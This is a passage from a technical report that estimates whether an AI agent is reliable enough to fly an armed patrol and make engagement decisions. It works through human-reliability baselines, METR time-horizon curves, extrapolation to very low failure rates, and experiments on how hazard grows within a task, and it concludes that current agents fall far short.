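|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| 5% (THERP "low") | 6% | 1 in 119,000 | 6 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 1 in 218,000 | 11 |
| 14% (THERP "moderate") | 15% | 1 in 303,000 | 15 |
| 50% (THERP "high") | 50.5% | 1 in 1 million | About 50 |
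| Complete | 100% | 1 in 2 million | 100 |

A tenth may be optimistic. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that THERP's levels never had a documented basis. They estimated the degree of dependence for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator, and got values from 20 to 100 percent. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and all eight had at least one double failure, which pushes the estimates up. The actions were also steps in one operator's work rather than one party checking another.

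If the guard shares a tenth of the agent's errors, catching all the others would raise the agent's error allowance only tenfold. Giving the guard different information from the agent's would help more than improving it in other ways. An interlock that uses only the aircraft's position and the boundary of the permitted area can't misclassify a fishing boat as a warship, but it also won't protect a fishing boat inside the area.

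An engineer also can't easily prove that the overlap is small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

### What human operators achieve

One error in two million engagement decisions may look like a reason to reject agents outright. But there is no good evidence that human operators reach that level either. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), from a research institute serving the electric power industry, surveys the lowest error probabilities that nuclear risk analysts use:

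| Source of the figure | What it covers | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance | A simple, familiar action with clear cues and plenty of time | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| MERMOS method | An allowance for failures that analysts didn't foresee | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SPAR-H method | The lowest value the method can produce | 1.25 in 100,000 |
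| NRC suggestion | All the human failures in one accident sequence combined | No lower than about 1 in 100,000 |

The NRC gives the last figure because analysts can't rule out random events such as a heart attack. These figures are conventions more than measurements, and EPRI acknowledges that none rests on objective evidence. EPRI also argues that the usual methods can overstate the risk when a crew has many hours to carry out a well-rehearsed action. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft NRC compilation by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), similarly warns that many older methods lack a strong basis in data.

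Measured failure rates can be much higher. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues studied the simulator exams that reactor operators take to keep their licenses and found that operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1 percent. Simulated accidents are harder than most of an operator's ordinary work, but a decision to attack isn't routine either.

Under the NRC's suggested floor, the patrol's human crew, including anyone who checked its work, would get credit for at best one wrong attack in 100,000 engagement decisions. That is 20 times the allowance, so the crew would need an interlock or some other device that stopped at least 95 percent of the remaining wrong attacks. The one-in-a-million limit applies to the weapon as a whole, and there is no reason to demand that an agent meet it alone when a human crew would not have to.

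Models can't necessarily take over both the operator's job and the checker's, because they may make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two people each erred independently once in 1,000 decisions, they would both get the same decision wrong once in a million. Two models that were ten times as accurate but shared a tenth of their errors would both be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But people share errors too. If the two people shared only 5 percent of theirs, they would both be wrong about once in 20,000 decisions, and the models would be the safer pair.

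## Extending a benchmark success curve to low failure rates

The patrol's failure budget allows the agent about 4.4 errors per 10,000 decisions for completing the mission, and one error per two million engagement decisions. METR's published horizons stop at a failure rate of one in five. To estimate horizons at the budgeted rates, an engineer has to choose a formula for the success curve, fit it to the benchmark results, and extrapolate to failure rates with few or no results. Researchers have tried three main formulas on METR's data. The formulas give similar results at middling success rates, but for the example agent their horizons at one failure in a million differ by a factor of up to a million.

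### A constant hazard rate

The simplest formula has one parameter, the hazard rate λ. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observed that METR's results roughly fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a human would need. The probability of success on a task of length t is then e^(−λt). The agent's 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, works like a half-life, so its chance of success is 25 percent on a task twice that length and 12.5 percent on one three times that length.

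If h is the 50 percent horizon, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(1/p) / ln 2. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of h, the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter rather than the third given by the formula. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the measurements were.

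The hazard rate would be constant if each task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get through every step, with no way to repair a mistake. One 60-minute task would then be exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Human results from 2025 didn't fit this pattern. People who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would reduce that to about 6 percent on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

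### Adding a shape parameter

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last, lets the hazard rate change. The probability of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k is the shape parameter. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for an aging engine.

In January 2026, the analyst Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every agent, with values that clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's range for the leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. For humans, the shape parameter was about 0.37.

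These results led Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in February 2026. Zhao disputes that a curve fitted across different tasks can reveal a falling hazard within any one of them. Either way, the curve's shape parameter matters for extrapolation because it determines how quickly the failure rate falls as tasks get shorter. On a Weibull curve with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the 99 percent horizon is about two minutes if the shape parameter is 0.6 and about 1.5 seconds if it is 0.37.

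Taken literally, this would mean that a human expert with a 40-hour horizon fails more than 1 percent of two-second tasks, which is hard to believe of a trained person doing familiar work. The low human shape parameter may come partly from combining people of different abilities in one curve. Ord pointed out in 2025 that the success rate of such a mixed group declines more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict, even if each person's hazard rate is constant. The combined curve could therefore fit METR's human data well and still poorly predict how often any one expert fails at an easy task.

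METR's own formula is the log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is again the 50 percent horizon and β is the shape parameter. The horizon at success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). The curve assumes that doubling a task's length always multiplies the odds of failure (failures per success) by 2^β. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's method as an application of item-response theory, which relates students' abilities to the difficulty of exam questions. Here task length stands for difficulty, and the formula doesn't depend on any account of how an agent goes wrong partway through a task.

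Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data. The choice matters a lot at high success rates. In Hamilton's fits, the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

### The example agent on three curves

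The example agent has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours. The log-logistic curve passes through both points when (1/4)^(1/β) equals one tenth, which gives a β of about 0.60. The Weibull curve passes through them with a shape of about 0.49 and a scale of about 84 hours. The constant hazard curve has only one parameter, so it can match only one horizon. Fitting it to the 50 percent horizon gives a hazard rate of about 0.0173 per hour.

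| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 62 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 70 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 1.5 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| 99.9999% | 0.2 seconds | 16 microseconds | 0.2 microseconds |

The columns diverge because, as tasks get very short, the chance of failure falls at a different rate under each formula. With a constant hazard rate, a task one tenth as long has one tenth the chance of failure. On the log-logistic curve, the chance of failure is nearly proportional to t^0.60, so a tenfold reduction requires a task about 46 times shorter. On the Weibull curve, the same reduction requires a task about 108 times shorter. Going from 99 to 99.9999 percent success takes four tenfold reductions, and the differences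 between the curves multiply with each one.

At 99 percent, the log-logistic and Weibull horizons differ by less than a factor of three, compared with the factor of twenty that Ord reports. In the example, both curves pass through the same two points. But curves fitted to the full data can differ modestly at 80 percent, and that difference can become large at 99 percent.

The bottom row has no physical meaning, because no one can complete a task in 16 microseconds. METR's shortest tasks take about a second, so even the constant hazard curve's 0.2 seconds is shorter than any task in the suite, as is the Weibull's 99.9 percent horizon.

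An engineer can avoid these absurd lengths by choosing a fixed task and calculating its failure rate. On a task that takes a person one second, the example agent would fail about once in 208,000 attempts with a constant hazard rate, once in 1,300 on the log-logistic curve and once in 500 on the Weibull. The requirement allows one error in two million engagement decisions. None of the curves gives a failure rate that low for any task long enough to be in the benchmark, and identifying a ship would presumably take a person longer than a second.

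A guard that independently stops 99 percent of wrong attacks would relax the allowance to one in 20,000. Under the constant hazard curve, the system could then make engagement decisions that take a person up to about ten seconds, but under the other two curves it still could not make any. If a program relied on the constant hazard curve here, people's lives would depend on the most optimistic of the three formulas being right.

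### Whether the agent can complete the patrol

The completion requirement is much closer to the measured success rates. We can apply the curves to it by assuming that each hour of the patrol is as demanding as an hour of human work on METR's tasks. This assumption is only a starting point, because flying time is a poor measure of difficulty.

| Curve | Success if the patrol is one six-hour task | Success if it is 240 independent 90-second tasks |
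|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, fitted at 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Constant hazard, fitted at 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Log-logistic | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Weibull | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The mission must succeed with probability 0.90, so whether the agent qualifies depends on the choice of curve. It barely qualifies under a constant hazard rate fitted to its 50 percent horizon of 40 hours. It would fail if that horizon were 39 hours, and METR's confidence intervals for recent models are far wider than an hour.

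The agent clearly fails under the other curves, which are more credible for this agent. The constant hazard curve fitted at 50 percent predicts 93 percent success on four-hour tasks, but the agent's measured rate is 80 percent. Fitting the curve at 80 percent corrects this error but lowers the 50 percent horizon from the measured 40 hours to about 12. The log-logistic and Weibull curves match both measurements. They also give similar results at six hours because that length lies between the two used to fit them.

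The right-hand column shows that only the constant hazard curve gives the same answer however the engineer divides the patrol. On the log-logistic curve, the agent fails about 1.2 percent of 90-second tasks, which is 26 times the allowance per decision. If the agent faced 240 such tasks and each failure ruined the mission, its chance of finishing would be about 0.06. That figure is not a forecast either, because six hours of routine flying decisions could easily be simpler than 240 of METR's short tasks. It shows how much the high-success end of the curve can lower the result of a calculation that treats each decision as a benchmark task.

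### METR's comparison of curves

In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much the choice of curve changes published horizons. His main test case was Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50 percent horizon at the time, about 12 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes, so the example agent's tenfold gap is realistic. Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's standard fit. Some used other formulas, including the Weibull, and others used methods without a fixed formula, such as simply averaging success rates over tasks of similar length.

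The reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50 percent horizon and 2 in the 80 percent horizon. Most of them lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models and raised the 80 percent horizons. These differences are modest compared with the statistical uncertainty METR already reports, but they grow with the success rate, even over the short range from 50 to 80 percent.

Much of the curve's flatness comes from failures on easy tasks. METR's formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet agents occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9 percent success and the agent achieves 90 percent, the fitting procedure penalizes the mismatch heavily and flattens the curve to reduce it. To measure the effect, Barry refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours,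 as expected with a better record. But its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be much steeper.

A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore change the estimate for tasks that take a working day. Shortly before, METR had found a related distortion in its own software, where a penalty term made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the term on March 3 lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

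One of Barry's alternatives sets a floor on the failure rate. It multiplies METR's success curve by 0.995, so the agent fails at least one attempt in 200, however short the task is. Barry based the number loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts, and did not consider it carefully. That floor is at least five times the failure rate that the NRC guidance gives for simple, familiar actions.

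With this floor, the example agent's probability of completing a six-hour task stays at 0.76, but its 99 percent horizon falls from 70 seconds to about 25, and it has no 99.9 percent horizon. Simplifying the engagement decision, however far, would not bring the agent near one error in two million. An engineer who used METR's standard curve would miss this limit, because in that formula the failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter.

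METR's data can't show whether there is a floor. Barry compared the curves by cross-validation, fitting each one with a family of similar tasks left out and then checking how well it predicted the results on that family. A log-logistic curve with the same shape parameter for every model performed best. METR's standard curve, the version with the floor and the Weibull all did about equally well. These scores depend mostly on tasks where failures are common, so a curve could misestimate a one-in-a-million failure rate by a factor of 100 with no measurable effect on its score.

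### Errors in the two fitted points

The extrapolation depends on two horizons, and both are uncertain. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not measure a 40-hour horizon directly. METR (2026) had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A few tasks can also shift a horizon substantially. When Barry left out the 34 tasks with publicly available descriptions, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well.

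Recorded task lengths are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors flatten the curve by mixing easier and harder tasks at each recorded length. The longest recorded lengths in the suite are also likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are.

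To correct for this, Barry added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended that trend backward to zero noise. With METR's standard curve, the correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 36 percent and raised its 80 percent horizon by 9 percent. Barry warns that the correction is very uncertain because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the 50 percent horizon.

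A systematic error in human times would distort the extrapolation less than random errors do. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If it moved all of them by the same factor, the curve would keep its shape, and every entry in the example agent's column would change by that factor. Random errors change the shape parameter, and its effect multiplies with each additional nine.

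Researchers also disagree about what the 80 percent horizon should mean. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, models differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. An agent might succeed 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, but less often on a randomly chosen one, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy tasks raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts the 80 percent horizon at 21 minutes for the average task and 0.8 minutes for a random task, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

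The random-task definition is the right one for a weapon, which has to deal with whatever ship appears. But Moss's figure may be too low. In the discussion below the post, a statistician who works with METR agreed with the definition but reported a model whose 80 percent horizons were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. METR's researchers also replied that their curve already comes close to the random-task figure, because they fit it to all the tasks at each length, both easy and hard.

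The next table shows how these disagreements would change the results for the example agent. The second-to-last row assumes an 80 percent horizon twice as long, as in the statistician's model. The last row assumes one that is a tenth as long, in line with Moss's estimate that the two definitions differ about tenfold. The noise correction uses Barry's percentages for Opus 4.6.

| Version of the curve | Success on a six-hour task | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
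|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0.76 | 70 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Weibull | 0.76 | 26 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Log-logistic with a floor of 1 in 200 | 0.76 | 25 seconds | None |
| Log-logistic, corrected for noise | 0.76 | 4.3 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Log-logistic, 80% horizon of 8 hours | 0.84 | 12 minutes | 47 seconds |
| Log-logistic, 80% horizon of 24 minutes | 0.64 | 0.03 seconds | 16 microseconds |

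In every row, the six-hour success rate is between 0.64 and 0.84, so an engineer can conclude that the agent misses the completion requirement. The 99.9 percent horizon, where it exists, varies by a factor of about three million, which is too much to support any conclusion.

### Letting the data choose the shape

All these formulas fix the general shape of the curve in advance. A spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly, lets the data determine the shape. METR's Kwa had recommended something similar for anyone with a large enough benchmark. Barry tried giving each model its own spline, but this did not improve on the best log-logistic fit. Nguyen and Fithian used a single spline for all 26 models they studied. It converts the time a task takes a human into the task's difficulty for AI, and each model has a single number for its ability.

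They found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. They also fitted a second version that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Both versions beat a strong form of METR's curve on all 12 of their cross-validated measures. Most of the gain came from models of roughly GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

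The flat stretch matters for the patrol, where many decisions might take a person a few minutes. On the log-logistic curve, the example agent's failure rate falls from 6.7 percent on 30-minute tasks to 1.4 percent on two-minute ones. An engineer who relied on that curve would expect the agent to fail on a two-minute piece of a 30-minute job only about a fifth as often as on the whole job. If tasks of the two lengths are about equally difficult, dividing the job this way would give the agent more chances to fail without making each piece much easier.

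Nguyen and Fithian report that the spline and log-logistic curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the practical difference may be small. But they compared success rates, and curves at 98 and 96 percent look close together on such a plot even though the second has twice as many failures. A spline's flexibility also can't make up for a lack of data on rare failures. Where strong models pass almost every run, there are only a few failures to fit it to.

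### How far down a curve can be read

METR (2026) would need 300 tasks in each band of task lengths to estimate a 99 percent horizon, which means about three expected failures per band. An engineer can apply the same standard at other success levels. If a band contains n diverse, correctly scored tasks, the curve is usable there down to a failure rate of about 3/n. Below that rate, the estimate comes mostly from the curve's formula rather than from the task results.

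Repeated runs of the same task don't count towards n. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases, a model either passed all its runs of a task or failed all of them, whereas the log-logistic curve would predict about 60 percent if runs were independent. A sixth attempt at a task therefore adds much less information than a new task.

METR's 228 tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours. Dividing that range into bands whose longest task is four times the shortest gives about eight bands, with an average of 27 tasks each. With 27 tasks, the rule allows failure rates to be read down to about one in nine. This limit is somewhat strict, since a fitted curve also uses data from neighboring bands. But even if all 228 tasks were in one band, the limit would be about one in 76, short of the one in 100 needed for 99 percent success.

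The example agent's predicted failure rate of 24 percent on a six-hour task is well above the lower limit of one in nine, while the patrol's completion requirement of one failure in ten is just below it. A benchmark of this size can therefore show that an agent is clearly too unreliable to complete the mission, but it can barely show that one is reliable enough. The failure rate allowed for an engagement decision is more than 200,000 times smaller than the limit, so an engineer should not use the curve for it.

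## Why the success curve does not show how failures build up during a mission

An engineer planning a patrol needs to know how the agent's hazard rate, its risk of failure at a given moment, changes during the flight. If most failures come early, a longer patrol adds little risk, but if errors pile up, it may be safer to stop after a few hours and start again. METR's success curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and METR scores each run only at the end, so the curve does not show how an agent did in the first hour of an eight-hour task.

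Suppose an agent has a 0.90 chance of completing a six-hour patrol. The table uses the Weibull formula with three possible shape parameters, which here describe how the hazard changes during that one patrol.

| Shape within the run | Share of failures in the last three of the six hours | Chance of completing a twelve-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling hazard) | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 49% | 0.81 |
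| 2 (rising hazard) | 74% | 0.66 |

If a fresh copy of the agent took over after six hours, and the last six hours were as hard as the first six, the chance of completing all twelve would be 0.81 in every row. Replacing the agent would raise the chance of success a lot if the agent's hazard rises over time, and lower it slightly if the hazard falls.

### Easy and hard tasks on one curve

Differences between tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one on the success curve. Suppose half the tasks on a benchmark are easy for the agent and half are hard. The agent has a 1 percent chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 20 percent chance in each hour of a hard one, and these rates stay the same throughout the task.

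| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| 5 hours | 95% | 33% | 64% | 5.9% |
| 10 hours | 90% | 11% | 51% | 3.0% |
| 20 hours | 82% | 1% | 41% | 1.3% |

The last column compares tasks of the given length with tasks an hour longer. The agent never becomes safer, but it fails nearly all the long, hard tasks, so its remaining successes come from easy ones. An analyst who had only the results for all tasks would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes about eight times safer over 20 hours.

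The failure rate falls only in the sense that, when nobody knows whether a patrol is easy or hard, ten hours without a failure are evidence that it is easy. The chance of getting through ten more hours is then 82 percent. But a program that flies the same kind of patrol every day may be flying the hard kind, for which the chance is 11 percent.

Statisticians call such hidden differences frailty, because they first studied them in people. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, describe an imaginary trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Carriers die at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time and the others at 0.1. Because carriers die sooner, the overall death rate falls from 0.3 towards 0.1, although no patient's risk changes. The effect is weaker when deaths are rare, since few carriers die. METR's curve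 depends heavily on tasks that agents often fail, so the effect could be strong there.

Pooling failure records from different components can even hide a rising failure rate. Engineers sometimes pool records to get a larger sample, and Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) warned them of this effect in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, a study funded by the US Army. In one of their examples, 70 percent of the units have a failure rate that rises as they wear out, and 30 percent have a constant one. The failure rate of the whole group starts to decline while about half of the units that wear out are still working.

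### What the log-logistic curve leaves open

Hamilton (2026) found low shape parameters, which persuaded Ord that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao showed that the success curves can't support this conclusion.

In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task. An agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and the shape parameter k describes how the hazard changes during a single task. Z can have any distribution across tasks, as long as the distribution is the same at every task length. Averaging the completion probability over tasks of each length gives the benchmark's success curve.

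If that curve is log-logistic with shape parameter β, the model can produce it whenever

k ≥ β

and not otherwise. Averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens a curve and never steepens it, so the fitted shape sets only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. The example agent has a β of about 0.60. Its curve fits a falling hazard with a k of 0.6, a constant hazard with a k of 1, and a steeply rising hazard with a k of 5, all exactly. More benchmark tasks would not help an engineer choose between them, because the three produce the same curve. The same limit applies to a fitted Weibull curve. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit had a shape of 0.53, which looks like a steep decline.

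An engineer can check whether this problem arises by dividing the 80 percent horizon by the 50 percent horizon. On a log-logistic curve this ratio is 4^(−1/β), so β is at most 1 exactly when the ratio is at most a quarter. Under this model, if the ratio is below a quarter, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. At exactly a quarter it cannot be falling, and above a quarter it cannot be constant either.

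The example agent's ratio is a tenth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's original study, put the typical ratio at about a fifth. Some models are borderline, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio is just over a quarter. Zhao estimated a β above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data, but for only one of 20 in the newer data.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

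Tasks of equal length differ enough in difficulty for the argument to matter. Repeated runs of the same METR task end the same way more often than they would if equally long tasks were about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for more agreement between runs than a task's general difficulty and an agent's general ability could explain. Two equally able agents may therefore find different tasks hard, so an engineer can't assume that a patrol is easy for one agent because another handled it well.

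In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for an AI. A task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. If difficulty follows a bell curve, about one in six tasks that take six hours is at least as hard as an average 28-hour task.

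This spread makes Moss's 80 percent horizon much shorter for a random task than for a task of average difficulty. The 50 percent horizons are the same under both definitions. Moss expects the gap at 80 percent to narrow in a model that allows for errors in the recorded human times.

Large differences in difficulty between patrols would partly help a weapons program. In the invented benchmark, the agent completes 60 percent of six-hour tasks overall but 94 percent of the easy ones. If patrols had the same mixture and a crew could recognize the hard ones in advance, the program could meet the 0.90 requirement by using the agent only on easy patrols, but it would need another way to fly the hard ones, which make up half the total.

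### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once gives an engineer some information about the hazard that single runs can't. In Zhao's model, two independent runs of the same task both succeed with probability e^(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaged over tasks, the chance of two successes at length t is therefore S(2^(1/k) t), where S is the ordinary success curve.

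With a constant hazard (k = 1), passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. The equivalent single task is 1.4 hours long if k is 2 and 3.2 hours long if k is 0.6. The example agent succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks. Two runs of the same 40-hour task would both succeed about 33 percent of the time if k is 0.6, 40 percent if k is 1, and 45 percent if k is 2.

Closer agreement between runs thus points to a rising hazard. Agreement comes from differences between tasks, which flatten the overall curve. The more they flatten it, the steeper each task's curve must be, and a steep enough curve means that the hazard rises with length.

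Zhao applied this method to METR's two public releases of run data. No 95 percent interval for k in the main analyses lay entirely below 1, so these analyses provide no evidence of falling hazards. For models with 50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely above 1. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a k of about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. The table counts these longer-horizon models, except those with too little data.

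| Data used | Older release: models with k clearly above 1 | Newer release: models with k clearly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent, but runs launched in the same batch might all fail because of the same server fault. This extra agreement between their outcomes would make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao repeated the analysis with runs from separate batches, and the interval for Opus 4.6 then just included 1. A direct test showed no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but in simulations the test usually failed to detect a correlation of 0.1.

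The analysis also assumes that the success curve is log-logistic, that the spread of difficulty doesn't change with task length, and that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun didn't depend on the results. The data can't confirm these assumptions. None of the ten newer results holds up when the analysis uses only measured human times (last row of the table), which is another reason for caution.

A study that Zhao cites also points in this direction, though it isn't independent confirmation because it used the same METR runs. In it, Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing all four of four attempts. The ordinary 50 percent horizon was about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long, which implies a k of about 1.6 in Zhao's model.

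### The prefix assumption

Even a perfectly measured k would describe only how success rates differ between shorter and longer tasks. To use it to describe what happens during a task, an engineer must make the prefix assumption, which is that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same part given as a separate task.

Suppose an agent completes 90 percent of three-hour patrols and 70 percent of six-hour ones. Under the prefix assumption, the first half of a six-hour patrol is as hard as a three-hour patrol, so the agent fails there 10 percent of the time. To finish at 70 percent, it must then fail in about 22 percent of the patrols that reach the second half, so the hazard rises. But the longer patrol might be harder from the start, perhaps because its briefing lists more ships. The agent could then get the same scores by failing about 16 percent of the time in each half, with no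 rise in the hazard.

Zhao proved that this ambiguity is general. When success rates fall with length for every task, an analyst can always draw a single survival curve through them by assuming that each shorter task is the opening of a longer one. No statistical method that uses only final scores can then detect that the assumption is false. A higher success rate on the longer version of a task would show that it is false, but analysts cannot detect the more likely problem, that length makes the early steps harder, from the scores.

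### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model gets a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so the correct answers to the first 24 steps are the same in both.

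In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. When the problems ended at step 24, 697 of 800 runs had all 24 steps right. When they continued to step 48, 573 of 800 runs had the same 24 steps right. If length made no difference, the model should do better on the shorter version about as often as on the longer one. Instead, it got the first 24 steps right less often in the longer version of 65 problems, more often in 17 and equally often in 18.

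The gap reappeared each time Zhao repeated the comparison. Each experiment used 100 new problems, except that the experiments in the second and third rows below used the same set. The recommended settings make the model's output less random than in the pilot.

| Comparison | Model | Steps in the short and long versions | Drop in runs correct on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
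| Replication, pilot settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

Zhao chose the main tests before collecting the data but did not file the plans in a public registry. Some of the drop for gpt-oss-20b may come from 69 long runs that produced no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

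Under the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did about equally well on the first six steps at both problem lengths. The difference came mainly in steps 19 to 24. Among runs with no earlier mistakes, the failure rate on those steps was 1.8 percent if the problem ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent if it continued.

Longer input caused most of the drop in accuracy on Qwen3-8B. Zhao gave the model the full 48-step lists but asked for only the first 24 results. Lengthening the lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3, a difference that could be due to chance. An added instruction offset part of the loss. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

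The longer lists added only 144 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. In many of the errors, the model seemed to have used a coefficient one or two places away from the right one. But the longer lists also led the model to write about 40 percent more, so Zhao couldn't separate the effect of trouble finding an entry from the effect of longer reasoning.

These experiments also provide direct evidence, without the prefix assumption, that the hazard rises. If the average hazard per step were constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average, so on at least some problems failure risk built up faster in the second half. In the replication with recommended settings, analyzing final scores alone exaggerated the rise, giving a k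 of about 7.5 compared with 4.2 from errors tracked within the runs. If longer software tasks are also harder from the start, the k of 1.9 for Opus 4.6 may be too high for the same reason.

Arithmetic chains are very different from a patrol because the model takes no actions and gets no results back. Both models are also small, but there is some evidence that larger models have a similar weakness. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts and put several into one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions together, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points. Questions that needed little reasoning were unaffected.

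The cause may be different, though. The open models that Li and colleagues studied produced less reasoning per question when given more questions, typically less than a third as much with ten questions as with one. In Zhao's chains, Qwen3-8B wrote more per step when the problem was longer, but its accuracy still fell. A longer patrol could create either problem if the agent starts with a longer list of waypoints and ships.

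### What an evaluator should record

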